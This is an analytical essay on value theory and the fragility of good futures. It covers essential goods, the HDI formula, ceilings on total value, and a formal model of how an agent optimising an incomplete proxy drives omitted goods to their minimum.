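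Another test doesn't involve gambles. Suppose someone you love has to spend their life in an experience machine, and you can choose between a mildly pleasant program and a wonderful one. If happiness had no value without contact with reality, the choice wouldn't matter, so anyone who would choose the wonderful program thinks happiness has some value even in the machine.

The machine also takes away several goods at once. Its users have no real friends, achieve nothing and are wrong about nearly everything that happens to them. If the value of a life were the simple average of its pleasure, friendship, achievement and knowledge, the machine would leave only a quarter of that value, even though the goods would not be complementary. So we would expect people to strongly dislike the machine, or Yudkowsky's second future, even if each good contributed separately.

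Smaller deceptions support the same conclusion. Parfit describes a parent in exile who tried to give his children a good start and will never hear from them again. Because of his mistakes, one child becomes unemployable, one has a breakdown and one becomes a petty thief. If a life goes better when we succeed in what we most want for it, these failures make the parent's life worse, although he never finds out. But it would be strange to say that his happiness in exile was worth nothing.

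### Lives that lack a major good

Real lives seem to provide counterexamples to the claim that some goods are essential. A hermit may live well without friends, and a prisoner may have a life worth living without much autonomy. A happy baby who dies at six months has achieved nothing and knows nothing important, but few parents would say that the child's life had no value. *The Elements of Well-Being*, by the philosopher Brad Hooker, discusses a theory that lists pleasure, important knowledge, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy as goods. On this theory, a life full of pleasure may be of low quality because it lacks the other goods, but this is a much weaker claim than that such a life has no value.

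A natural reply is that these people lack the good only in part. The hermit remembers friends or reads authors he feels close to, and the prisoner can still decide what to think about. Even a trace of an essential good may preserve much of the value. Under the geometric mean of ten goods, 1% of an essential good keeps 63% of the value, so the case of a hermit with a hundredth of the usual friendship is compatible with friendship being either essential or inessential.

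But if a trace of friendship preserves most of the value of a hermit's life, it should also preserve most of the value of a future whose designers cared too little about friendship. Almost every realistic failure to provide friendship would then be mild, even though friendship would be essential in theory.

The baby is a better counterexample, because it is hard to find any achievement in six months of life. Someone who thinks achievement is essential might answer that it needs to exist somewhere in the world, not in every life. This position is coherent, but it makes individual lives irrelevant as evidence about the value of worlds, so its defenders can't cite bleak lives to support it either.

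A good may also be necessary for an excellent life without being necessary for a life worth living. Parfit compares fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love with an endless life that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. He accepts that each extra day of the endless life is good for the person living it, but does not believe that any number of such days would make it the better life.

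Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, disagrees. Doubling the length of Parfit's fifty-year life while making each year 95% as good seems clearly to improve it. So does making the same change again. After 90 such steps, each year is only 1% as good as at the start, but the life lasts about 6 × 10²⁸ years. If every step is an improvement, this long, drab life is better than the original. Anyone who sides with Parfit has to find a step at which doubling the length of a life fails to make up for a 5% drop in quality.

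### The price of a year of life

Anyone who combines several goods in one number has to decide how far one can make up for another, and the Human Development Index shows how easily that decision goes wrong. When UNDP replaced the index's ordinary average with a geometric mean in 2010, *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, a post published by New York University's Development Research Institute, defended the change as a way to introduce imperfect substitutability, meaning that the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement. For instance, a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should gain more from better health than it would have before.

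That describes diminishing returns, not complementarity. UNDP could have built in diminishing returns by averaging the square roots of the scores. The geometric mean also adds complementarity, and it lowers the overall score of any country whose three scores are unequal. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) found that, with the data held constant, the switch to the geometric mean sharply reduced the scores of countries near the bottom, a large share of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

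An index that combines income with life expectancy implicitly prices a year of life at the extra income per head that would raise the index by as much as one more year would. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that UNDP's reports had never discussed this price explicitly. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2012) found that the new formula had greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, while valuing extra schooling at many times its economic return. Slight economic growth could raise a poor country's index even if its people were dying younger.

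The extreme case is Zimbabwe in 2010, where the income score was near zero and the price of an extra year of life was about 50 cents of income per head. Life expectancy was about 27 years above the index's floor, so one more year would have raised the health score by 1/27, or 3.7%. Under a geometric mean, a 3.7% rise in the income score has the same effect on the index. Income per head was only $13 above its floor, so an extra 50 cents would have been enough to produce that rise.

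The next table gives the price under four formulas, with the same data and the same upper and lower limits for each score.

| How the index combines the three scores | Price of one more year of life, Zimbabwe 2010 | Are the scores complements? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | $19 | no |
| Average of square roots | $3 | no |
| Average of logarithms | $0.50 | no |
| Geometric mean | $0.50 | yes |

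The price is only 50 cents because the new index has very steep returns to income near the floor, which make a few cents seem enormously valuable. An average of logarithms has the same steep returns but no complementarity, and it gives exactly the same price. The two formulas rank countries identically, so they must agree about every trade-off. Ravallion's complaint about the price could therefore apply to a simple sum, whereas complementarity is essential to Anand's complaint that the new index lets an extra year of life add less in a poor country than in a rich one.

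Ravallion proposed an index from a family developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. These indices apply a curve to each score and then add the results, as an average of square roots does. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that they give more sensible trade-offs than the official index but less sensible rankings of countries. People may thus favour one formula when they judge trade-offs and another when they judge whole countries.

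### What illness does to the value of money

UNDP chose its formula, but economists have tried to measure whether health and money are complements. In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) used the Health and Retirement Study, a survey that tracks older Americans' health, finances and wellbeing over time, to compare how much reported wellbeing falls when people with high and low long-run incomes become ill. If illness makes spending less valuable, richer people have more to lose, so their wellbeing should fall more and the gap between rich and poor should narrow.

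The gap in wellbeing between rich and poor does narrow among people in worse health. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases is associated with a 10% to 25% fall in the value of extra consumption, relative to its value to someone with no chronic disease. An earlier version of the paper gave a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 17%. On these figures, health and consumption are complements, but the effect is modest. The result also depends on treating the scale used to report wellbeing as cardinal. If unhappy people's answers bunch together at the low end, the measured gap would narrow even if illness didn't change how much money mattered to them.

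Gambles avoid that problem but give a less consistent answer. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring multivariate risk preferences in the health domain*, offered people choices that combined changes in wealth with changes in length of life. For gains, people tended to prefer being sure of one gain or the other to an even chance of both or neither, so longevity and wealth were substitutes. For losses, they tended to prefer the even chance of both or neither, as they would if the two were complements.

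People may simply approach losses differently from gains, but the pattern also fits the function 1 − e^(−xy), in which the goods x and y are complements when scarce and substitutes when plentiful. If the goods in a good life combine like that, experiments with comfortable people who stand to gain something will underestimate how strongly those goods complement one another.

The larger difficulty is extrapolating from ordinary amounts of a good to none at all. Suppose one standard deviation of illness reduces the value of extra consumption by 10%. If each further standard deviation removes the same amount, consumption becomes worthless after ten. If each instead removes 10% of the remaining value, 35% is left after ten, and the value never reaches zero. Both patterns start with the same 10% fall, so researchers can hardly tell them apart by surveying people with a few chronic diseases.

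A person with no health at all is dead, and consumption is worth nothing to them. Nobody could have guessed that from a fall of 10%, so weak complementarity at ordinary amounts doesn't show that a good is inessential. We have no equally clear case for friendship or knowledge. Every human society has had some of both, so judgements about a world with neither have to rest on imagined cases like Nozick's, in which people may be reacting to the tank as much as to the missing good.

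## Limits on total value and where the curve is applied

Diminishing returns can make a missing good matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the curve applies to each good or to the total. Suppose a world has 1,000 units of resources to divide among ten equally important goods, and an evaluator uses the same curve as for repeated experiences:

φ(x) = x / (x + 1).

If the evaluator applies φ to each good and adds the results, a world with 1,000 units divided evenly among the ten goods is worth 9.90, while a world with all 1,000 units in one good is worth 0.999. If the evaluator adds up the goods first and applies φ to the sum, both worlds are worth 0.999, so neglecting nine of the ten goods does not reduce total value.

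Goods are independent when each has its own curve of diminishing returns, as in √x + √y, and substitutes when a single curve applies to their sum, as in √(x + y).

Because the curve is increasing, applying it to the sum doesn't change the ranking of certain outcomes, but it can change the ranking of gambles. Under φ, ten units for certain are worth 0.91 and an even chance of 1,000 units or none is worth 0.50, whereas on the plain total the gamble is worth fifty times as much as the certain ten units.

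### Making up for poor quality with quantity

Let N be the number of units of resources in a future and q their average quality, from 0 for worthless uses to 1 for the best possible use. If total value has a ceiling, it might be

V = φ(Nq).

With 10,000 units, V is 0.9999 at a quality of 1 and 0.99 at a quality of 0.01. A 99% shortfall in quality therefore reduces the value by about 1%, and quality would have to fall to 0.0001 before half the value was lost. But at a quality of 0, the value is 0 regardless of the number of units.

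So if quality depends on an essential good such as consciousness, a severe shortfall of it may hardly matter, but leaving it out entirely still destroys all the value. The same applies when quality is a product of several factors. With the six listed factors, which multiply to 0.021, this future would have a value of 0.995.

The result depends on applying the curve to the total. The next table applies the same curve in different places, again with 10,000 units, and gives each value as a share of the value at full quality.

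| Where the curve applies | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.01 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere: Nq | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| The total: φ(Nq) | 99.99% | 99% | 0% |
| The quality of each unit: Nφ(q) | 67% | 2% | 0% |
| The number of units: qφ(N) | 50% | 1% | 0% |

A curve on the number of units makes size unimportant but does not protect against poor quality, while a curve on the quality of each unit protects against it a little. Only a curve on the total lets quantity make up for nearly all of the shortfall.

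Moorhouse and MacAskill say this can happen if a civilisation uses a great many resources inefficiently, or if it gets things right rarely but often enough. An average quality of 0.01 might mean that every life is 1% as good as it could be, or that one unit in a hundred goes to the best possible use and the rest produce nothing. The formula φ(Nq) gives both futures the same value. Someone who thinks that no number of barely good lives could match a smaller number of excellent ones should reject it, even if they like that it allows for waste.

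Low quality may well be the default. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, and cite a survey in which over half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what a future civilisation could build. But if they are right, it matters a great deal whether value has a ceiling that applies to the total.

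### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

A ceiling on total value is attractive mainly because it avoids reckless gambles, such as giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia (the happy world of a hundred billion people) for a tiny chance of the best feasible future. A ceiling low enough to do this would also seem to make a very good future easy to reach.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures would count as "mostly great", meaning worth more than half as much as the best feasible future, and fussy if hardly any would. They argue that most views that put a ceiling on total value are fussy.

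They argue that if the ceiling covers the whole universe, other civilisations may already have used up the steep part of the curve. Humanity would then be adding value along a short, almost straight stretch. The next table shows how quickly this removes the protection against poor quality. It assumes humanity has 10,000 units of resources and uses them at a quality of 0.01.

| Value-producing units elsewhere | Share of humanity's possible contribution achieved |
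|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2% |
| 10 million | 1% |

A background a hundredth as large as humanity's potential is enough to cut the share achieved from 99% to 50%. With a large background, scale also matters again. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible.

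Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background population, which our choices can't affect, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. It includes past animals and any distant aliens. They think it is plausibly also much larger than everything our descendants could ever create. The first estimate is fairly secure, but the second depends on how common life is in regions nobody can observe.

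They also prove that, with a large enough background population, theories that multiply average welfare by a curve on population size agree with one that values each new life at its welfare minus the background average. If that average is 0.5, then 10,000 new lives at a welfare of 1 add 5,000, and 10,000 lives at 0.01 subtract 4,900. Someone who holds such a theory would prefer extinction to a vast future of barely good lives, so the ceiling here makes poor quality worse than it would be if welfare were simply added up.

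### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A defender of easygoing views can instead apply the ceiling to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor, and on this approach the number of other bubbles doesn't matter. The ceiling must still be low, because a very high one would leave humanity on the nearly straight part of the curve.

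Caring about one's own difference can conflict with caring about how good the world is. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that works as follows with the curve φ. A fair coin decides whether the rest of the world contains 10 units of value (heads) or none (tails). Option A adds 10 units either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails.

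| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Difference made on heads | Difference made on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Option A leads with equal probability to a world worth 10 or 20, and option B to a world worth 10 or 21. B is better for the world because it stochastically dominates A, meaning that it offers the same chance of reaching any level up to 20 and a better chance of exceeding 20. But if φ is applied to the difference each option makes, A is worth 0.91 and B only 0.48. Even if the 21 were a billion, B would be worth no more than 0.5.

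In another of their examples, the conflict leads two agents to a worse outcome. Each agent can choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm as bad as losing one, or a risky project, which saves four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so four lives are certain to be saved. But an agent who applies φ to the difference they personally make values the safe project at 0.5 and the risky one at 0.4. Both agents therefore choose the safe project, and together they achieve a net gain of two lives instead of four.

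Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but they do not call them morally inappropriate. Their conclusion therefore allows for someone who wants to judge how well humanity does with its own share of the universe. But a curve applied to that judgment doesn't measure how good the future is, so it can't show that a flawed future is nearly as good as the best one.

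The conflict with stochastic dominance may also be repairable. *Better difference-making views* suggests sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcome goes with heads and which with tails. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, option A gives 10 or 20, and option B gives 10 or 21. After sorting, A makes a difference of 10 in both the worst and best cases, while B makes a difference of 10 in the worst case and 11 in the best, so B ranks higher, as it should. *Better difference-making views* acknowledges that most of its repairs have a drawback: the comparison between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Still, the dominance objection counts mainly against the simplest version of the view.

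### Curving goods and bads separately

So far the examples have involved only good things. Once a future also contains bad things, such as lives of suffering, an evaluator with a ceiling must decide whether to apply the curve before or after subtracting them. With g units of goods and b units of bads, the two methods are

separate: V = φ(g) − φ(b)

netted: V = φ(g − b), when g is at least b.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future of 10 goods and 1 bad with a future of 5 goods and no bads. The second future is worth 0.83 whether the evaluator applies separate curves to goods and bads or subtracts the bads from the goods before applying a curve. The first future is worth 0.41 with separate curves, which makes it worse than the second, but 0.90 if the bads are subtracted first, which makes it better.

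The two results differ because the single bad falls on the steepest part of its own curve, where it lowers the total by 0.5. When it cancels the tenth good instead, it lowers the total by 0.009. With separate curves, even a billion goods could not make up for the one bad, because the mixed future could never be worth more than 0.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use this to show how small a share of bads could spoil a vast future. They suppose that common-sense utopia around one star is at least halfway to the ceiling, and that bads have a curve of the same shape. If a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars it could reach and devoted one part in 10²² to bads, the bads would add up to one star system's worth, which is at least halfway to the limit on how bad things can be. The goods can contribute at most 1, so the future would be worth no more than about half of what was achievable. One part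 in 10²² of global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

One star system's worth of bads is a tiny share, but it is as bad as common-sense utopia is good, which might mean a hundred billion people living in misery. Giving this much suffering great weight is therefore less strange than the tiny share makes it seem.

The next table shows a stranger implication of separate curves. In it, a civilisation grows while its mixture stays the same, with bads making up 1% of all units.

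| Total units, 1% of them bads | Goods and bads curved separately | Netted first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

Beyond a certain size, each additional region makes the whole worse even though 99% of the region is good, because the value of the goods has reached its limit while the disvalue of the bads is still growing. An evaluator who started by thinking that a good civilisation needn't be enormous ends up thinking that an enormous one is nearly worthless unless it contains almost nothing bad.

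The method also needs a rule for what counts as one good or one bad. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, finds separate curves implausible because the unit could be a moment, a whole life or a galaxy. Suppose ten people each have 10 units of pleasure and 1 of pain. If moments are the units, there are 100 goods and 10 bads, and the world is worth 0.08. If lives are the units, each life is a good of 9 and there are no bads, so the world is worth 0.99. The choice of unit can therefore determine whether a civilisation in which every life is good on balance passes the test.

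Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that there is any meaningful limit on how bad things can get. If goods and bads have separate curves, a world with 100,000 bads and no goods is worth almost exactly −1. Adding a billion more bads and a single good would raise its value to about −0.5, which seems clearly wrong. Netting has a similar problem near its lower limit, where a coin toss between vastly more suffering and no suffering at all looks like a great improvement.

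If value has a ceiling but no floor, however, tiny risks of terrible futures can dominate every choice. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future a value of −10,000 on such a view, against 1 for the best. About a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future would then cancel out an otherwise certain best future, and an evaluator might prefer extinction. They note, as an exception, that extinction might leave our part of the universe to aliens who are even more likely to make things terrible.

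### Netting and the tipping point

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a view with a limit on total value is probably easygoing if it nets goods against bads and its ceiling is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. They reject this view partly because it lets a small change to a future greatly change how good that future is. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them out is as good as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

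That is hard to accept, but the ceiling is only part of the reason. If value is simply added up with no ceiling, the million galaxies of suffering still cancel out, and adding the single utopia improves the universe as much as creating it in an empty one. Many people will be repelled by the idea that happiness elsewhere can cancel such suffering. The ceiling then makes the remaining difference look large, because whoever set it had already decided that one common-sense utopia had most of the value of the best possible future.

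The tipping point also matters less when nobody knows the exact balance of goods over bads. Suppose a common-sense utopia contains 4 units of good, which gives it a value of 0.8 on its own, and the existing balance could be anywhere from minus a million to plus a million units. If the value of bads has a limit of the same size as the value of goods, adding the utopia raises the expected value by only about 0.000004. A sudden jump at the tipping point therefore has little effect on a choice between gambles whose possible balances span millions of units.

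The commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* proposes avoiding the jump by multiplying average welfare by a curve on population size. One more happy star system hardly changes the average across millions of galaxies, so it can't change the verdict. A coauthor of the paper agrees and traces the idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, but replies that the theory must still apply to the difference humanity makes, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look very attractive. The proposal has another drawback for anyone who wants protection against slightly wrong values, because it is the formula qφ(N) from the earlier table, under which halving a future's quality halves its value.

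Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that easygoing views are only a small fraction of the possible views. This is weak evidence against them, because the number of ways to build a theory with a ceiling has little bearing on which theory is most plausible. Their specific objections are stronger, and the most serious is that applying the curve to the difference humanity makes doesn't measure how good the world is.

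### Should a defender of a ceiling accept "mostly great"?

Whether a future counts as mostly great depends on its value on a scale set by how gambles are ranked. Someone who applies a ceiling to total value can hardly reject this scale, because the ceiling only affects how gambles are ranked. When outcomes are certain, φ(Nq) ranks futures exactly as Nq does. Anyone who defends a ceiling because they prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best future is already using the scale.

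Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is nothing special about drawing the line at one half. On their figures, a civilisation with one bad star system in 10²² could have nearly half the value of a perfect one. It would narrowly fail to be mostly great, but the fragility claim requires it to be almost worthless. A view can therefore be fussy in their sense without supporting that claim.

The benchmark is also less strict than the argument about bads suggests, because the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, may itself contain bads. Suppose it contains ten star systems' worth, and that one star system's worth is enough to bring the disvalue of bads halfway to its limit. With separate curves, the best feasible future is then only 0.09 of the way to the ceiling. A future with twice as many bads is at 0.048, which is 52% of the benchmark and so mostly great. Whether one part in 10²² spoils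 the future therefore depends on how many bads the best feasible future contains, which the shape of the curve doesn't determine.

The zero point also needs to be defined carefully. Another commenter points out that humanity might go extinct only after a million pleasant years, and one of the authors agrees that they should have specified near-term extinction. The correction matters most when the ceiling on total value is low, because a million good years might already come close to it.

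Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 can also mislead someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling, because averaging on this scale treats the step from extinction to the best future as equally important on every view. If such a person gives equal weight to the three views in Moorhouse and MacAskill's table, two with a ceiling and one without, common-sense utopia averages 0.53 and seems to be mostly great. The same method implies that when astronomers learned around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, the weight of the view without a ceiling should have fallen to less than a billionth of what it was, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider absurd. They tentatively conclude that views without a ceiling should have more influence on choices among futures better than extinction. That would give an uncertain person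 reason to aim higher than common-sense utopia, but it would not make common-sense utopia worse by the standards of someone confident that value has a low ceiling.

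## Maximising a list of goods that leaves one out

The calculations so far have mostly started with some good already missing or scarce. But a maximiser whose aims leave out a good has no particular reason to destroy it. The argument for fragility therefore requires an explanation of why leaving a good out would make it disappear.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers an explanation by modelling a designer who gives a powerful agent an incomplete list of goods to pursue. In the public reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS released with the paper (2020), one reviewer traces the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had remarked that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values.

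### Why omitted goods fall to their floor

In this model, a state of the world is a list of amounts, one for each good. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The true value function and a cost function both increase with the amount of each good, and a state is possible only if its cost is within a fixed limit. Each good also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

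The proxy increases with each good it includes and does not depend on the others. The agent starts in some state and gradually moves the world through possible states towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles in a final state, every unmentioned good is at its floor. Suppose instead that some community wellbeing remained above its floor. The agent could reduce wellbeing slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy score. It could then use those resources to increase advertising revenue, which would raise the score. So the supposed final state did not have the highest score, and the agent would not have stopped there.

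The proof assumes that wellbeing always uses up resources that the agent could spend on something else. That assumption fails if happier users click on more advertisements, because cutting wellbeing might then reduce revenue. Another NeurIPS reviewer complains that the result depends heavily on assumptions of this kind. In a school, the theorem applies to exercise that takes time away from maths, but not to exercise that children need in order to concentrate on maths.

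In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth calls a proxy that mentions only some of the goods a subset proxy. He suggests that Theorem 1 explains why correlations between a proxy and true value can vanish under heavy optimisation, a step that Carlsmith thought needed more explanation. An agent with resources to spare can increase two goods together, but once it reaches its resource limit, it can increase one only by reducing the other.

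But a good can fall to its minimum without any harm. In one of Neth's examples, x units of one good and y units of another are worth x + 2y, and x + y can't exceed 5. If the proxy includes only y, the agent gives up as much x as it can to get more y. This also maximises true value, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x. If the proxy includes only x, the agent does harm, because giving up a unit of y loses 2 units of value and the extra unit of x adds only 1.

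### Unlimited loss without complementarity

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which omitting any good can cause unlimited harm. The condition is that, ignoring the floors, the states that stay within the cost limit and are worth at least u form a compact set for every level of value u. Compact here means that the set includes its edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. The function x + 2y fails this condition because one can keep trading x for y without end, and value keeps rising.

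If the condition holds, then for any omitted good and any level of value u, a low enough floor on that good leaves the agent at or below u. Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the floor allows it, the agent can beat that score by reducing the omitted good a little further and using the freed resources to get more of a good it cares about. The new score is higher than that of any state worth at least u, so the agent ends up in a state worth less than u.

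The reviewer who complained about the assumptions paraphrases the theorem as saying that moving arbitrarily far does arbitrarily great harm unless one can move arbitrarily far without doing it. That is a fair criticism, since the condition is close to the conclusion. The more informative result is Proposition 1, which describes a class of value functions that meet the condition. It uses a quantity that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the sensitivity of a good:

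sensitivity of good i = (∂V/∂xᵢ) / (∂C/∂xᵢ).

This is roughly how much value a little more spending on the good would buy. The condition for Theorem 2 holds if

- the sensitivity of each good never rises as the amount of that good grows, and eventually approaches zero;
- value and cost are both sums, with a separate term for each good;
- an extra unit of any good always costs at least some fixed amount.

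Sensitivity can fall because the good has diminishing returns, because each extra unit takes more resources to produce, or both. Since value is a sum, its cross-derivatives are zero and the goods are not complements. Diminishing returns can therefore make the loss from omitting a good unlimited even without complementarity.

The proposition relies on the agent having limited resources, so that it can't keep increasing some goods forever without reducing others. As it moves resources from the omitted goods to the rest, each unit moved adds less value than the one before, while taking it from an omitted good loses at least as much value as before. Eventually the losses exceed the gains, and they continue to do so however much more the agent moves.

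For example, let x and y be changes from a starting point, so that they can be negative, with x + y at most 0 and

V = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y).

Each further unit of either good adds half as much as the one before. The starting value is −2. An agent that cares only about x will trade away as much y as the floor allows. If it can trade one unit, the value falls to −2.5. With ten units it falls to about −1,024, and with twenty to about −1 million. No amount of extra x could add more than 1 to the total, while each further unit of y lost lowers the total by twice as much as the last.

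Diminishing returns make it dangerous to leave out any good, because a good whose quantity falls far enough becomes more valuable at the margin than the others, however unimportant it seemed at first. When value was x + 2y, it was safe to leave out x.

The unlimited loss requires a good that can fall without limit, or at least very far. Wealth can turn into debt and pleasure into suffering, so it makes sense that they could fall far below zero. It is harder to see how a world could contain less than no knowledge or novelty.

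### Four goods with a floor of zero

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example has a floor of this kind. Total value is the sum of the four goods, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Negative amounts also use up resources (the square of −3 is 9), so an agent maximising two of the goods has no reason to push the others below zero.

The best state has 5 units of each of the four goods, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, weighted equally. The agent then ends with about 7.07 units of each and none of the other two goods, for a total of 14.1, which is 71% of the best value.

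The agent may do some good before it reaches that point. Suppose the website starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 16. As the agent moves resources to revenue and engagement quality, the total can rise to 20, when all four goods are at 5. It then falls back to 16, when the two pairs have swapped their starting amounts, and finally to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation shows the same rise and fall.

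When the amounts have swapped places, the proxy score is already 99% of its maximum. The next table gives the value at that point and at the end, as a share of the best value, under four ways of combining the goods.

| Value function | 7, 7, 1, 1 (99% of the highest proxy score) | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 (highest proxy score) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80% | 71% |
| Sum of square roots | 82% | 59% |
| Geometric mean | 53% | 0% |
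| Product | 8% | 0% |

When value is a sum of square roots rather than a plain sum, an agent that stops at 99% of its maximum score does slightly less harm, but one that reaches the maximum does considerably more. Diminishing returns make the first units of each omitted good the most valuable, and the agent destroys those units to gain the last 1% of its score.

Even so, a sum of square roots keeps more than half of the best value. In general, if V is the sum of xᵢ^ρ over n goods, with ρ between 0 and 1, and the agent pursues m of them, the share of the best value that remains under this constraint is

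(m/n)^(1 − ρ/2).

| Goods the agent pursues | Sum (ρ = 1) | Sum of square roots (ρ = 0.5) | Limit as ρ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 2 of 4 | 71% | 59% | 50% |
| 1 of 10 | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| 1 of 100 | 10% | 3% | 1% |

More steeply diminishing returns lower the share because the resources taken from the omitted goods add less value elsewhere. But they can't lower it below the proportion of goods that the agent pursues, since each of those goods gets at least as much as it would in the best state. If value is one of these sums and no good contributes less than zero, an agent that omits one good in ten destroys at most a tenth of the value. It can destroy nearly all the value only by omitting nearly all the goods, as when a maximiser without boredom fills the world with one type of experience out of a thousand.

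The loss in the plain-sum column comes from rising costs. If each unit of a good always cost the same, a plain sum would lose nothing, because resources would be equally useful wherever the agent put them. A sum of square roots would then keep 71% with two of the four goods, the same as a plain sum with squared costs. The two cases are mathematically identical because, if x units of a good cost x², spending r on it buys √r units. Rising costs therefore have the same effect as diminishing returns to spending.

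### Changing the list along the way

Falling sensitivity also suggests a way to avoid the loss. At the start of the website example, putting a little more into revenue adds seven times as much value as putting the same amount into wellbeing. When all the goods are at 5, the sensitivities are equal. Past that point, value is more sensitive to wellbeing than to revenue, which the designer can take as a sign to change the proxy.

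Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer can reach the best state by repeatedly updating the list. At each step, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive goods, and the agent must hold all the others constant. The proof assumes that the condition for Theorem 2 holds, that marginal costs don't fall as goods increase, and that the value function has no increasing returns.

In practice this is very demanding. Neth objects that the designer would need to measure every good and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Holding the other goods constant can also be undesirable. A NeurIPS reviewer gives the example of a growing tree whose height isn't on the list. The agent would have to keep cutting the tree back.

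Neth considers a less ambitious policy of stopping optimisation when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but that can be hard to judge if the damage is delayed or if the omitted goods were left out because nobody can measure them.

### Floors and limits on how bad things can get

Neth has two objections to treating Theorem 2 as a general account of why proxies fail. He illustrates the first with two goods, happiness x and beauty y, where true value is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and

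2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than a world that started with 3 units of each, for a total of 6. It is slightly better than a world that started with 2 units of each, for a total of 4, even though the agent has destroyed all the beauty.

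This value function satisfies the compactness condition, yet the agent does no harm relative to the starting point (2, 2), because beauty can't fall any further. If the floor for beauty were −1, the final total would be 3.29, which is worse than either starting point. With a floor of −10, it would be −5.68. Theorem 2 implies that harm occurs if some floor is low enough, but it doesn't establish that any actual floor is that low.

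His other objection is that the condition excludes every value function with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than some amount m, then all states within the cost limit are worth at least m. That set isn't compact, because one can reduce a good forever without exceeding the cost limit. For example, the function

V = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

always lies between 0 and 1, so it fails the condition. But it ranks outcomes exactly as x + y does, and an agent that maximises happiness alone leads to the same final state whichever function the evaluator has. As with the product and the sum of logarithms, a change of scale alters the property without altering the ranking.

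Theorem 2 also differs from the fragility claim in how bad the outcome is. Under the theorem, value falls without limit, so the outcome eventually becomes far worse than extinction, whereas Yudkowsky fears a future with almost no value. The theorem therefore fits the worry about futures full of suffering better than the one about dull futures.

### Two conditions about balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that he thinks describe proxy failure better. One of them, Minimal Balance, is that every best possible state has at least one omitted good above its floor. Since the agent drives all omitted goods to their floors, its final state can't be among the best.

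Actual Balance holds if some omitted good is above its floor in the starting state, and every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than the starting state. If this condition holds, the agent eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

| Condition | What it implies about the agent's final state | Changes to V that preserve the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | As bad as you like, if an omitted good's floor is low enough | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
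| Minimal Balance | Not the best possible | Any change that leaves the same states best |
| Actual Balance | Worse than the start | Any change that keeps the ranking of states |

Someone can therefore accept Minimal Balance without ranking all outcomes, as long as they have a view about which are best. Actual Balance requires comparing outcomes with the starting state, but it doesn't require a cardinal scale. In the example of happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds if the world starts at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails if the world starts at (2, 2).

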